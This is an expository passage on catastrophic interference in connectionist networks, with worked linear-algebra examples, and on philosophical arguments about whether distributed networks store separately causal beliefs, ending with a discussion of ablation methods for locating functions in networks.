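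ΔW x_old = η (t − W x_new) (x_new · x_old).

The last bracket is the dot product of the two inputs, which measures their overlap by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Learning a new pair therefore changes the response to an old input in proportion to this overlap and to the network's error on the new pair.

The formula doesn't include how long the network practised the old pair. This fits French's complaint in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times. The formula also shows why addition was a hard test. McCloskey and Cohen coded each digit by switching on three neighbouring units out of twelve, so consecutive digits shared two of their three units. The numbers in 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 shared five of their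 six active units, and the plus sign was the same. Without a hidden layer, any correction for 2 + 4 would have carried over to 1 + 4 at nearly full strength.

Consider again the four-weight matrix W = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], which turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Suppose we teach it to turn (1, 0) into (0, 0). Its present answer is (1.5, −0.5), so the error is (−1.5, 0.5). With a learning rate of 1, a single step corrects this error completely and produces the matrix

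[[0, −0.5], [0, 1.5]].

The input (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with each of the old inputs, so both old outputs shift by the full (−1.5, 0.5). The response to (1, 1) becomes (−0.5, 1.5), and the response to (1, −1) becomes (0.5, −1.5). A smaller learning rate produces the same total shift over more presentations. At a rate of 0.1, seven presentations of the new pair produce just over half of it.

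The input (1, 0) is the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a network without activation functions must map it to the average of their outputs. No four weights in W can therefore fit all three pairs, and some forgetting was unavoidable. It was avoidable in McCloskey and Cohen's network, which could learn all the sums when they were mixed together in training.

A smaller case shows how training can miss a solution that exists. Suppose a network has learned only to map (1, 1) to (1, 1), and its weights are those of component A, [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]. Training it only to map (1, 0) to (0, 0) reduces the left-hand weights to zero but doesn't change the right-hand weights, because the second input unit is off. The response to (1, 1) therefore falls to (0.5, 0.5). To preserve the original response, the right-hand weights would have to rise as the left-hand ones fell. Training on the two pairs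 in alternation would do this, reaching the matrix [[0, 1], [0, 1]], which gets both pairs right.

If a network with hidden units has linear output units, the formula applies to its last set of weights, with hidden activations in place of inputs. Interference then depends on how many active hidden units the old and new items share. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, reports that an overlap of only two active hidden units can almost completely erase an earlier pattern, and that about half of the hidden units are normally active for any pattern. Adding hidden units therefore also adds chances for overlap. Interference hardly changed when Murre increased the hidden layer from 5 units to 20, and Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 units.

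Overlap does not always do harm, because a weight change made for a new item may happen to suit an old one. When a network already trained on facts about various animals was then trained only on the fact that penguins swim but cannot fly, its answers about other birds became much worse, but its answers about fish improved slightly.

### What follows about location

New learning destroys old memories because both depend on the same weights, but this does not show that the old memories had no parameters of their own. Before W was trained on (1, 0), each association had its own component, A or B. The training damaged both associations because (1, 0) overlaps with both inputs, so the update moved the weights in a direction that affected both.

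Two associations can share weights without interfering. Suppose we teach W to answer (1, −1) with (3, −3) instead of (2, −2). The delta rule adds half of B to W, which gives [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. All four weights have changed, and all four help to produce the response to (1, 1), but that response is still (1, 1) because the two inputs have a dot product of zero. McCloskey and Cohen concluded that at least some interference will occur whenever new learning alters weights involved in representing old learning. This is false in general, but it may be close to true for networks with hidden layers and ordinary training, in which two patterns usually overlap at least a little.

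The collapse on the ones counts against the localisation claim that sums with a 1 and sums with a 2 depended on separate groups of weights. If they had, training on the twos could not have ruined performance on the ones. But the experiment can't show whether the ones had a component of their own, spread over weights that the twos also used.

Interference also limits how long a localisation claim stays correct. After the network has learned the new pair for (1, 0), subtracting A changes the response to (1, 1) from (−0.5, 1.5) to (−1.5, 0.5) instead of abolishing it, so the subtraction no longer removes anything recognisable as a memory. Researchers who locate a function in a language model therefore have to check the location again after further training.

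### Lost knowledge and lost access

A wrong answer doesn't show that the weights have lost the information needed to produce the right one. In the damaged version of W, the two left-hand weights are zero and would be zero whatever they had been before, so nobody could recover their old values from the matrix. But the two right-hand weights are unchanged. The network gets both old pairs wrong, but its total squared error on them is 5, compared with 10 for a network whose weights are all zero, so it has a head start in relearning them.

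In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory by comparing how fast someone relearned a list with how fast they learned a comparable new one. If they relearned the old list faster, they must have kept something of it, and the difference is called savings. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this measure to McCloskey and Cohen's network. They removed the sums that appeared in more than one set, which left 16 ones and 16 twos. They trained the network for 40 epochs (passes through a set) on the ones and 40 on the twos. Then they retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had not been trained on before. If it had lost the ones completely, they should have been no easier to learn than the threes.

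Averaged over ten runs, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the other set during the first 25 epochs of retraining. Networks that learned both sets from scratch had equal difficulty with each, so the ones were not simply easier sums.

Hetherington and Seidenberg report that accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5 percent to 86.3 percent in three epochs and to 97.5 percent in five. This is poor evidence of savings, because the network did about as well on the threes over the first five epochs. The evidence that some learning had survived is the gap that opened later. The same caution applies to their demonstration with Seidenberg and McClelland's reading network. Twenty trials of PINT made the network's pronunciation of TINT worse, and two trials of TINT then brought the error below its original level. Without a comparison with an unfamiliar word, this shows that the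 network learns TINT quickly, but not that it had retained it. Later work on small networks also found cases of forgetting that quick relearning could not repair.

Savings show that something remains, but not what it is or why the network fails to use it. The part of the network that stores an association may have survived while a part that the answer must pass through has not. Suppose both outputs of the original W are multiplied by one more weight, g, which normally equals 1. If later training drives g to 0, the network outputs (0, 0) for every input, although W is unchanged. Retraining only g on the pair for (1, 1) brings it back to 1, which also restores the correct response to (1, −1) without any practice on that pair.

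The version of W that learned (1, 0) does not recover in this way. If we retrain it on (1, 1) alone, its response to (1, −1) stays at (0.5, −1.5), since the two inputs are orthogonal. Recovery of items left out of the retraining is therefore better evidence of surviving knowledge than fast relearning of the retrained items. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the retrained items could teach the network a general rule that also covers the others. The pair for (1, 1) could not do that here, because it contains no information about what (1, −1) should produce.

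Researchers now ask the same question about language models, which can also lose skills when training continues on new data. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these losses often reflect a decline in what they call task alignment, roughly the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task, rather than a loss of knowledge. In controlled experiments on a synthetic dataset, they found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt the alignment established by earlier training. Freezing the model's bottom layers, those nearest the input, while training the rest substantially improved performance in four settings where a model learns one thing after another.

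One would expect this improvement if the bottom layers hold knowledge worth protecting. But freezing any large group of weights limits how much training can change the network, so it might reduce forgetting even if storage and access were not separate. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) makes a more specific claim that would be easier to refute. It proposes that task alignment is mostly only a few tokens deep, so a disturbance at the start of an answer can look like the loss of everything that should have followed. If so, retraining only the output layers should restore performance, just as retraining g alone restored both responses.

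The cleanest evidence that seemingly lost abilities can remain in the weights comes from changing the prompt, which leaves every weight as it was. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. Unless the prompt itself supplied what was missing, the weights must still have contained it. The paper also cites the finding that brief training on a few old examples can undo some forgetting, and concludes that accuracy at a single point in training is not enough to distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. It leaves open what hides the knowledge and whether further training on the new data alone could bring it back.

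A researcher therefore cannot locate a skill just by finding the weights whose change made it disappear. Changing g abolished both of W's associations, although g stored neither. Language models may still lose knowledge in some cases.

### Keeping memories apart by design

If overlap causes the damage, one remedy is to build or train the network so that different memories use different parts of it. The designer then imposes locations on the memories instead of looking for them afterwards. A lookup table is the extreme case. It gives every item its own entry, which prevents interference, but it cannot generalise.

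French looked for a compromise he called semi-distributed representations, in which each item activates a few hidden units strongly and the rest hardly at all. He measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller activation at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), for example, have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3.

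To reduce the overlap, French "sharpened" the hidden activations during training. For each input, he picked the k most active hidden units and moved them towards 1, while moving the others towards 0:

a_new = a + α(1 − a) for the k chosen units, and a_new = a − αa for the rest.

He set α to 0.2, so an activation of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if its unit is among the chosen ones, and an activation of 0.5 falls to 0.4 if its unit is not. He treated the difference between the old and new activations as an error and used backpropagation to adjust the weights into the hidden layer. He then trained the network on the correct output in the ordinary way.

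French tested this in a network with eight units in each layer, which learned eleven associations and then one more. He measured how many cycles the network took to relearn one of the original eleven, stopping at 500, and averaged over twenty runs.

| Units sharpened | Average cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

The minimum at two makes sense given the number of available patterns. With one strongly active unit out of eight, there are only eight distinct patterns for twelve associations. With two, there are 28, which is enough. Sharpening more units than necessary brings back the overlap. French tentatively suggested a rule of this kind for choosing k, the number of units to sharpen.

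His method gives each association a small group of hidden units, which other associations can also use. Even when two hidden patterns don't overlap, learning a new association can disrupt an old one. The weights from the hidden layer to the output won't interfere, but learning can still change the weights into the hidden layer, and therefore the hidden pattern that an old input produces.

*Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a later workshop, reports that sharpening also failed on large data sets because localised representations left too few possible patterns. French had moved on to a technique that kept hidden patterns distributed but made them less similar. At the same workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky reported that sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation, whereas methods that narrowed the range of inputs to which each hidden unit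 responds did impair it. So whether separating the patterns harms generalisation depends on the method, and French's earlier claim that a trade-off is inevitable was too strong.

### Rehearsal

Other remedies preserve old memories without assigning them to particular units. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that schools don't teach arithmetic in separate blocks, and they trained a network on overlapping sets, gradually replacing old sums with new ones. The network still answered 91 percent of the ones sums correctly 35 epochs after it last practiced them, and after 2,730 presentations of other sums.

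Murre found that this result did not carry over directly to networks learning random patterns. Retraining the network on the few most recent patterns along with each new one helped hardly more than training in separate blocks. Interference fell greatly when the same number of old patterns was instead chosen at random from everything the network had learned so far.

Murre argued that every successful method, including rehearsal, works by reducing or circumventing overlap in the hidden layer. For this to be true, "circumventing" must be read broadly. The small example with the pairs for (1, 1) and (1, 0) has no hidden layer, and the overlap of its inputs is fixed, yet alternating between the pairs leads to weights that satisfy both. The old memory survives because the two columns adjust to each other, and both still help produce it.

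Rehearsal requires stored copies of the old examples. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, avoided this requirement with a network in two parts, one for learning and one for storage. When a new pattern arrives, the storage part receives random inputs, and these inputs and its responses become training examples for the learning part. The examples, called pseudopatterns, roughly preserve the information in the storage part. The learning part trains on them together with the new pattern, and its weights then replace those of the storage part. A network trained this way forgets old patterns gradually.

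French compared the two parts with a proposal by McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly about the brain, in which the hippocampus learns new material quickly and passes it on gradually to the neocortex. His network separates new learning from old storage only until the weights are copied across, after which old and new memories again share one set. French found that this process produced semi-distributed representations without any special rule for creating them, so memories may still have become easier to separate. But the design doesn't require each memory to have its own weights.

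### A price on every weight

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) proposed a method, elastic weight consolidation, that attaches an importance to each individual weight. After the network has learned an old task, training on a new one minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters overall, and Fᵢ is the importance of parameter i. The penalty acts like springs that pull the parameters back toward their old values, with stiffer springs for the more important ones.

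Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to small changes in the parameters. In a linear network trained on squared error, Fᵢ is the average squared activation of the weight's input unit. If the old task involved only the input (1, 0), the left-hand weights would have an importance of 1 and the right-hand weights an importance of 0. The network could then learn anything about (0, 1) without penalty or damage to its performance on the old task.

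The method does less well if the old task is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), with weights [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], and the new task is to turn (1, 0) into (0, 0). All four weights now have an importance of 1. If L_new is half the squared error and λ is 1, the method ends with a compromise between the two tasks.

| Training | Response to (1, 0), should be (0, 0) | Response to (1, 1), should be (1, 1) |
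|---|---|---|
| Old pair only | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Then new pair, no penalty | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Then new pair, elastic weight consolidation | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Both pairs in alternation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

No value of λ gets both pairs right. Raising it only moves error from the old pair to the new one. The solution in the last row lowers each left-hand weight by 0.5 and raises each right-hand weight by 0.5, and these changes cancel on the old input. The penalty counts all four changes, so it is twice as large for this harmless combination as for lowering the left-hand weights alone, even though lowering them alone halves the old response.

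Elastic weight consolidation thus assumes that the damage to an old task is the sum of the damage done by changing each weight separately. That is reasonable when the task depends on some weights much more than others, but it fails when the task depends on a combination of weights whose individual values can vary as long as the combination is preserved. The method also assumes that sensitivities measured at the end of the old task still hold after the weights have moved. Even an accurate Fᵢ measures only how much the old behaviour depends on a weight, not what the weight contributes to it.

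The full Fisher information includes a term for every pair of weights, and a penalty based on it would be zero for the combination of weight changes whose effects cancel. With those terms, the small network would learn the new pair and keep the old one. But the number of terms grows with the square of the number of weights. For Seidenberg and McClelland's reading network, which has 172,000 weights, the matrix would have nearly 30 billion entries.

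## Whether one stored fact can have its own causal role

Training a network on new material can erase many old memories at once when those memories share weights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued from shared storage that if human memory works like a certain kind of distributed network, people do not have beliefs at all.

### The argument against beliefs

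We ordinarily explain what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat this practice as a theory that posits beliefs. In their main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have used one belief or both, and there is a fact about which he used.

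In the common-sense view, people can also gain or lose beliefs nearly one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He must then also have forgotten that something is in the refrigerator, but we wouldn't expect him to have forgotten unrelated facts, such as his own address.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Everyday psychology takes beliefs to be separate states with meanings, each of which can cause a conclusion or an action while others lie idle. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity.
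2. In some networks, every fact is stored across the same weights, and no hidden unit stands for anything in particular.
3. Such a network therefore has no distinct part that represents one fact and not the others.
4. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact caused an output while another lay idle.
5. If the best models of human memory are networks of this kind, nothing in people answers to the everyday notion of a belief, and there are no beliefs.

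Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that human memory works this way, so their conclusion is conditional. They also exclude networks that only show how brain-like hardware could run a more traditional memory system, because the beliefs would then exist in that system. They accept that a false theory can be about real things, as Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory was about the planets. In other cases the thing itself is rejected, as when chemists concluded that phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding whether beliefs are more like the planets or phlogiston is a judgement call.

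The third and fourth steps are the important ones for anyone trying to understand a network. If they hold for every network with shared weights, no set of parameters in such a network can have the role of storing a particular fact.

### Two networks and one extra fact

Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units coded a subject (dogs, cats or fish) and the other eight coded a property, such as having fur. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

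Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". They found widespread differences between the weights of A and B, but none they could identify as the representation of the extra fact. They concluded that it is senseless to ask which part of Network B stores the fact, or whether the fact played a role on a given occasion. In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved, so by contrast a theorist can add or delete one proposition by adding or deleting a node.

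Widespread differences between the weights of A and B are weak evidence for this. When NETtalk was trained from different random starting weights, it ended up with quite different final weights. Unless A and B started from identical weights, many of the differences between them may have nothing to do with fish or eggs.

The input codes, which Ramsey and colleagues list, also show that the extra fact did have some weights of its own. The code for having eggs is 11001000, while the code for every other property begins with two zeros. The first two property units are therefore off for all sixteen original propositions, so the eight weights from them to the hidden units affect only the answer to "Fish have eggs". One can choose new values for those weights so that "Fish have eggs" gives every hidden unit the same total input as "Fish have legs", which the network had learned to reject. The network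 would then reject "Fish have eggs" too, but its other sixteen answers would not change, so it would have lost a single belief, as Henry did.

This removes only the seventeenth proposition, because the original sixteen share all their property units with one another. But it is not clear that Network A stored sixteen separate facts. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs have at least four of the last six property units on, while the codes for scales, fins and gills have exactly two. All sixteen answers therefore follow from one rule: dogs and cats have the properties with four or more of these units on, and fish have the properties with two. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

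Two hidden units would be enough to apply it. One would switch on when the subject is a fish and at least four of the six units are on, and the other when the subject is a dog or cat and only two are on. Either hidden unit, when on, would turn the output off. The network would answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" because neither hidden unit would switch on, and it would have no separate memory of dogs having fur.

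Backpropagation may not have found this solution. If it did, the network lacks a separate part for each proposition because the facts are regular, and a traditional program that stored only the rule would lack such parts too. The philosopher Egan (1995) notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that traditional models also don't have an explicit data structure for each of a person's many standing beliefs. Defenders of the models say that people derive most of these beliefs from a smaller stored core, but they haven't explained how the derived beliefs come to play a role in thought.

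### From shared weights to shared activity

Egan accepts that many distributed networks have no distinct part for each proposition, but denies that the fourth step follows from the third. It would follow only if a representation had to be a distinct part to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue for that. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The gene's complicated chemical structure may not be a significant unit in biochemistry, but geneticists can still say that the gene causes the disease.

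The comparison shows that a cause described in one science need not be a clearly bounded object in another. It does not tell us which of two beliefs produced Clouseau's conclusion when either could have. A geneticist can say what would count as one gene acting and another not, and anyone who defends the view that distributed networks have beliefs needs to be able to do the same for two facts stored in the same weights.

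In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) used an actual network to try to show that one stored fact can have its own causal role. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too, and they offered their network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread across the network.

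Such a counterexample works only if the same representation is both distributed and separately active. The eggs in Network B do not meet this condition, since we can remove them separately only because they have their own weights.

Two shared weights are enough to meet it. In the four-weight matrix of the opening section, each of two associations had a removable component, although both used every weight. The top row, (1.5, −0.5), can serve as Clouseau's memory. Suppose these two weights lead to an output unit with a threshold of 0.5, which switches on when he concludes that the butler is lying. The input is (1, 1) when he has the train in mind, (1, −1) when he has the hotel in mind, and their sum, (2, 0), when he has both in mind. The weights are the sum of a train component, (0.5, 0.5), and a hotel component, (1, −1).

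| In mind | Train component adds | Hotel component adds | Output | Output without train component | Output without hotel component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hotel | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When Clouseau has only the train in mind, both weights affect the output unit's total, and both belong partly to the hotel component. But that component adds nothing to the total, because its effects through the two weights cancel. The assumption that Forster and Saidel attacked is therefore false. The three rows are the three possibilities that common sense allows, and the network gives the same result in each.

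Propositional modularity requires lasting states that are active on some occasions and idle on others, and the two components meet this requirement. One might object that the rows differ only in their inputs, so the difference lies in what Clouseau is thinking about rather than in his stored beliefs. But which proposition becomes active in a semantic network also depends on the question put to it.

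Ramsey and colleagues had considered two other candidates for the stored belief. One was the pattern of hidden activations that a proposition produces, which for "Dogs have fur" in Network A was (21, 75, 73, 12). They objected that a network has at most one such pattern at a time, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when not thinking about it. The other candidate was the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition lasts, but they could not see how one could be causally active in an episode while another was not. A component of the weights avoids both objections because it lasts as long as the weights do, and one can calculate what it adds on each occasion.

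They also conceded that the discovery of a hidden system of separate encoding in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument. They could not prove that such a system was impossible, but thought their critics had to show that one was likely. Clouseau's two weights show only that one is possible. So the fourth step does not follow from shared storage alone, but it could still be true of a particular network.

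### Where the small example stops

The example is favourable because it is linear until the final threshold, so the components' outputs add up, and because its two inputs do not overlap (their dot product is zero). Even when inputs overlap, one can still divide a matrix into components that each contribute to the output for only one input, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others.

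Network A's inputs do not satisfy even this weaker condition. The input for "Dogs have fur" is exactly the input for "Dogs have fins" plus the input for "Dogs have paws" minus the input for "Dogs have scales". In the property units, for instance,

00001100 + 00110011 − 00110000 = 00001111.

If a change to the weights into the hidden layer leaves every hidden unit's total input the same for the propositions about fins, paws and scales, it also leaves the totals for "Dogs have fur" the same, so it cannot remove that proposition. No such change can remove any one of the sixteen propositions while keeping the totals for the others the same, because their inputs lie in a space of only six dimensions and each is a combination of the others. The method that separated Clouseau's beliefs therefore cannot separate these.

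The activation functions make it harder to say what is possible. A change that slightly altered the totals for the other fifteen propositions might leave all their outputs on the correct side of the cut-offs while pushing "Dogs have fur" to the wrong side. Or the later weights might magnify a small disturbance and make several answers wrong. Finding out would require testing the change on the trained network, as researchers have since done with single facts in language models.

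### Testing for a cause by taking it away

The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that there must be a fact about which beliefs caused an action, but thought that we could find it without locating a separate part for each belief. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's test is that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she had not believed that there was a crash, but she would still have dialled if she had not believed that cats have fur. The test gives the right answer about both beliefs, however much their storage overlaps.

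Stich replied with a case in which Clouseau reaches his conclusion from the belief about the train alone. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich thought such cases were common, because people often have several beliefs that could lead to the same conclusion.

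In a network, an experimenter can partly avoid this problem by removing a component while keeping the input fixed. In the first row of the table, removing the train component changes the output from 1 to 0. The fixed input prevents Clouseau from thinking of the hotel instead, so the test gives the right answer. Stich's scenario corresponds to removing the component and also changing the input from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which keeps the output at 1.

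But holding the input fixed does not help in the third row. Clouseau has both beliefs in mind, and both contribute, since their components add 1 and 2 to the total. Yet removing either belief leaves the output at 1, so judged by removal, neither was a cause. Removing one component can therefore miss its contribution whenever another is sufficient by itself. To find the contribution, one must look at the total before the threshold or remove both components together.

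### Beliefs as descriptions of the whole system

Clark's other reply, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, is that a good high-level description may group together mechanisms that are physically quite different. Talk of beliefs could do this even if no belief corresponds to a discrete state in the processing, so the reply does not depend on finding separate causes inside the network.

Ramsey and colleagues drew a further argument from their two networks, A and B. Everyday psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions. A, B and countless other networks could all store this information, but Ramsey and colleagues claimed that connectionist theory could not describe anything these networks have in common. The similar groupings of sounds in retrained versions of NETtalk are some evidence against this claim, because they show that networks whose individual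 weights look unrelated can share a describable feature. However, these groupings are of sounds, not beliefs, and NETtalk does not show that all networks storing one fact would share a feature specific to that fact.

Clark goes further in *Dealing in Futures*, arguing that to say someone believes something is to comment on the skills and knowledge of the whole organism. Many different inner resources may support those skills, and the facts that make the description true are not facts about any particular subsystem. Clark points out that brain damage can break up, in unexpected ways, what looks like one ability, such as recognising everyday objects.

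This protects beliefs from the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, but only by giving up the claim that each belief has a location, so it would not tell a researcher which parameters to change to remove one. It also makes it harder to say how a particular belief causes a particular action, which Clark eventually accepted. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) reports that Clark came to reject the idea that everyday psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes.

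Stich objected that philosophers, including himself, cannot discover by reflection alone what ordinary people think about beliefs. Egan does offer some evidence, noting that by the age of six or seven children can explain people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and that nothing suggests they have any view about how these are stored. She concludes that in everyday psychology beliefs are internal causes whose form is left open. This conclusion supports her against the claim that beliefs must be discrete parts, but it also counts against Clark's later position, because it implies that people regard beliefs as causes.

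By then Stich was also no longer confident that a false theory of belief would mean there are no beliefs. He suspected that there is no determinate answer to whether a mistaken theory describes real things incorrectly or uses terms that refer to nothing. That doubt affects the fifth step of the 1990 argument, but not the question of whether a network has a separately active component for each fact.

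### How much approximation is acceptable

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives an intermediate answer. He calls the activities of individual units subsymbols, because many of them together play the role of one symbol in a traditional model. At this lower level, the network satisfies many numerical constraints at once, none of them absolute. At a higher level, strict rules for manipulating symbols may describe the network's competence, but its actual performance will typically depart from them, so descriptions in terms of concepts are approximations.

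His best-known example is coffee. In the kind of network he has in mind, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have what he calls a family resemblance, but no single pattern occurs in all of them.

The same can happen to Clouseau. Suppose he thinks of the hotel in a different context, making the input (1, −0.8) instead of (1, −1). The hotel component now adds 1.8 and the train component adds 0.1. The belief about the train therefore contributes about 5 percent of the total, and removing it would not change the conclusion. For most purposes, "he inferred it from the hotel" would be a good description.

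In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's article, Stich warned that the consequences might be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested. The disagreement is partly about which episode in the history of science is the best comparison. Smolensky likened traditional models of the mind to classical mechanics, which quantum mechanics replaced but which still works well for large objects. Ramsey and colleagues preferred a comparison with the caloric theory, which explained heat as a fluid that turned out not to exist.

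Neither comparison can be right for all networks. The approximation in the example is good because we can calculate its error, which is small. If twenty components each supplied a twentieth of the total, naming one as the cause would be badly misleading, even though each had a precise role. We have to measure how closely a network fits the everyday picture, and the fit may differ from one fact to another within the same network.

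### One unit for each item

Modellers can avoid the difficulty by giving each item its own unit. The psychologist Mike Page defended this approach in *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology: A Localist Manifesto* (2000). He defines a localist model as one in which some units each stand for a single item, though it may also have distributed representations. He argued that psychologists should prefer localist models because they can reproduce many of the attractive properties of fully distributed models and can handle problems that are difficult for those models.

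If Clouseau's beliefs were stored in a localist network, one unit would represent the belief that the hotel was closed and another the belief that the train was cancelled. We could tell which belief he used by checking which unit was on and whether it influenced the conclusion. The network could also learn something new mostly by changing a new unit's connections, which would reduce interference with the old ones.

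David Plaut and James McClelland replied in *Stipulating versus Discovering Representations* (2000) that Page's approach gives the modeller too much freedom, because someone who can simply declare what a unit stands for can build almost any theory into a model. They preferred to combine general computational principles with assumptions about the particular task, and let learning discover representations that work. The resulting model could help explain why a mind or brain is organised as it is, which a modeller who had chosen the organisation could not claim to have done.

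This is a good objection to a localist model meant to explain how people come to represent things. It is weaker when a psychologist has independent evidence for the units and wants to test what follows from them, which is how Coltheart recommended using hand-wired networks. It also does not rule out local units that a network learns for itself, such as the nationality unit in Hinton's family-tree network.

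## What damage to a network can show

Removing a unit can show what a network loses without it, which naming the unit does not. For example, one could remove the nationality unit in Hinton's family-tree network and see whether the network begins to mix up the English and Italian families, as the unit's name suggests it would. Neurologists have long drawn conclusions about the brain from injuries in this way. Researchers working on a network can also choose the injury, repeat it as often as they like and undo it.

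Observing activations cannot replace this experiment. Researchers often train a second program, called a probe, to read some property of the input from a network's activations, but the network may not use that property. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Suitable equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To find out what a network uses, they turn to a test from the philosophy of science, under which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else is held fixed.

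### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A parameter set is necessary for a task if the network cannot do the task without it. It is sufficient if the network can do the task with all other parameters removed. It is specific to the task if removing it does not harm performance on other tasks. In trained networks, all three are usually matters of degree, measured by how far performance falls.

The four-weight matrix W turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Some of its parts pass these tests and others fail. Suppose its outputs are also multiplied by the extra weight g, which equals 1. In the last column of the table, g stays at 1 and everything in W except the named part is removed.

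| Part | Response to (1, 1) without it | Response to (1, −1) without it | Response to (1, 1) with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (1, 1) |
| Top-left weight | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, −2) | (1.5, 0) |
| Weight g | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Component A is necessary, specific and sufficient for the association between (1, 1) and (1, 1). The other two parts are necessary for it but neither specific nor sufficient. If an experimenter tested only the response to (1, 1), removing g would look the same as removing A.

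Removing a part and testing the network on one task measures the part's necessity for that task. Testing other tasks as well measures its specificity, but only with respect to those tasks. Measuring sufficiency requires keeping the part and removing the rest, as researchers do when they learn a mask that keeps some weights and switches off the others. The result still depends on what counts as the rest, since A would produce nothing if g were also removed.

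A part can also be sufficient without being necessary. When Clouseau had both the train and the hotel in mind, each component of his memory was enough on its own. An ablation that has no effect therefore does not show that the part was unused.

### What to put in a part's place

When an experimenter removes a unit, the next layer still has to receive some number in place of the unit's activation. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a chosen set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input, picked at random.

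These methods can disagree completely. Suppose a unit always has an activation of 1. The output unit adds this to an input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total reaches 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The network therefore copies x. If we set the constant unit to zero, the total never reaches 1.5, so the network is wrong whenever x is 1. If we instead replace the unit's activation with its mean, or with its value on another input, the activation is still 1 and the network's output doesn't change.

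Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for a picture of a dog, −1 for a cat and 0 for a picture with no animal. One later unit turns on when this activation is above 0.5, another turns on when it is below −0.5, and the network reports an animal if either is on. We test the network on equal numbers of dog and cat pictures.

| Replacement | Accuracy with steady unit ablated | Accuracy with animal unit ablated |
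|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 0% |
| Mean over the test inputs | 100% | 0% |
| Value from another test input | 100% | 100% |
| Value from a set in which a third of the pictures have no animal | Not applicable | 67% |

Zero ablation of the steady unit gives a false positive if the claim is that the unit carries information about x. For the animal unit, the mean of the dog and cat values happens to equal the value that means "no animal". Swapping values among dog and cat pictures removes only the information about which animal is present, which the task does not need. Including pictures without animals in the swap also removes some of the information that the task does need. Anyone who reports an ablation therefore has to say which inputs supplied the replacement values.

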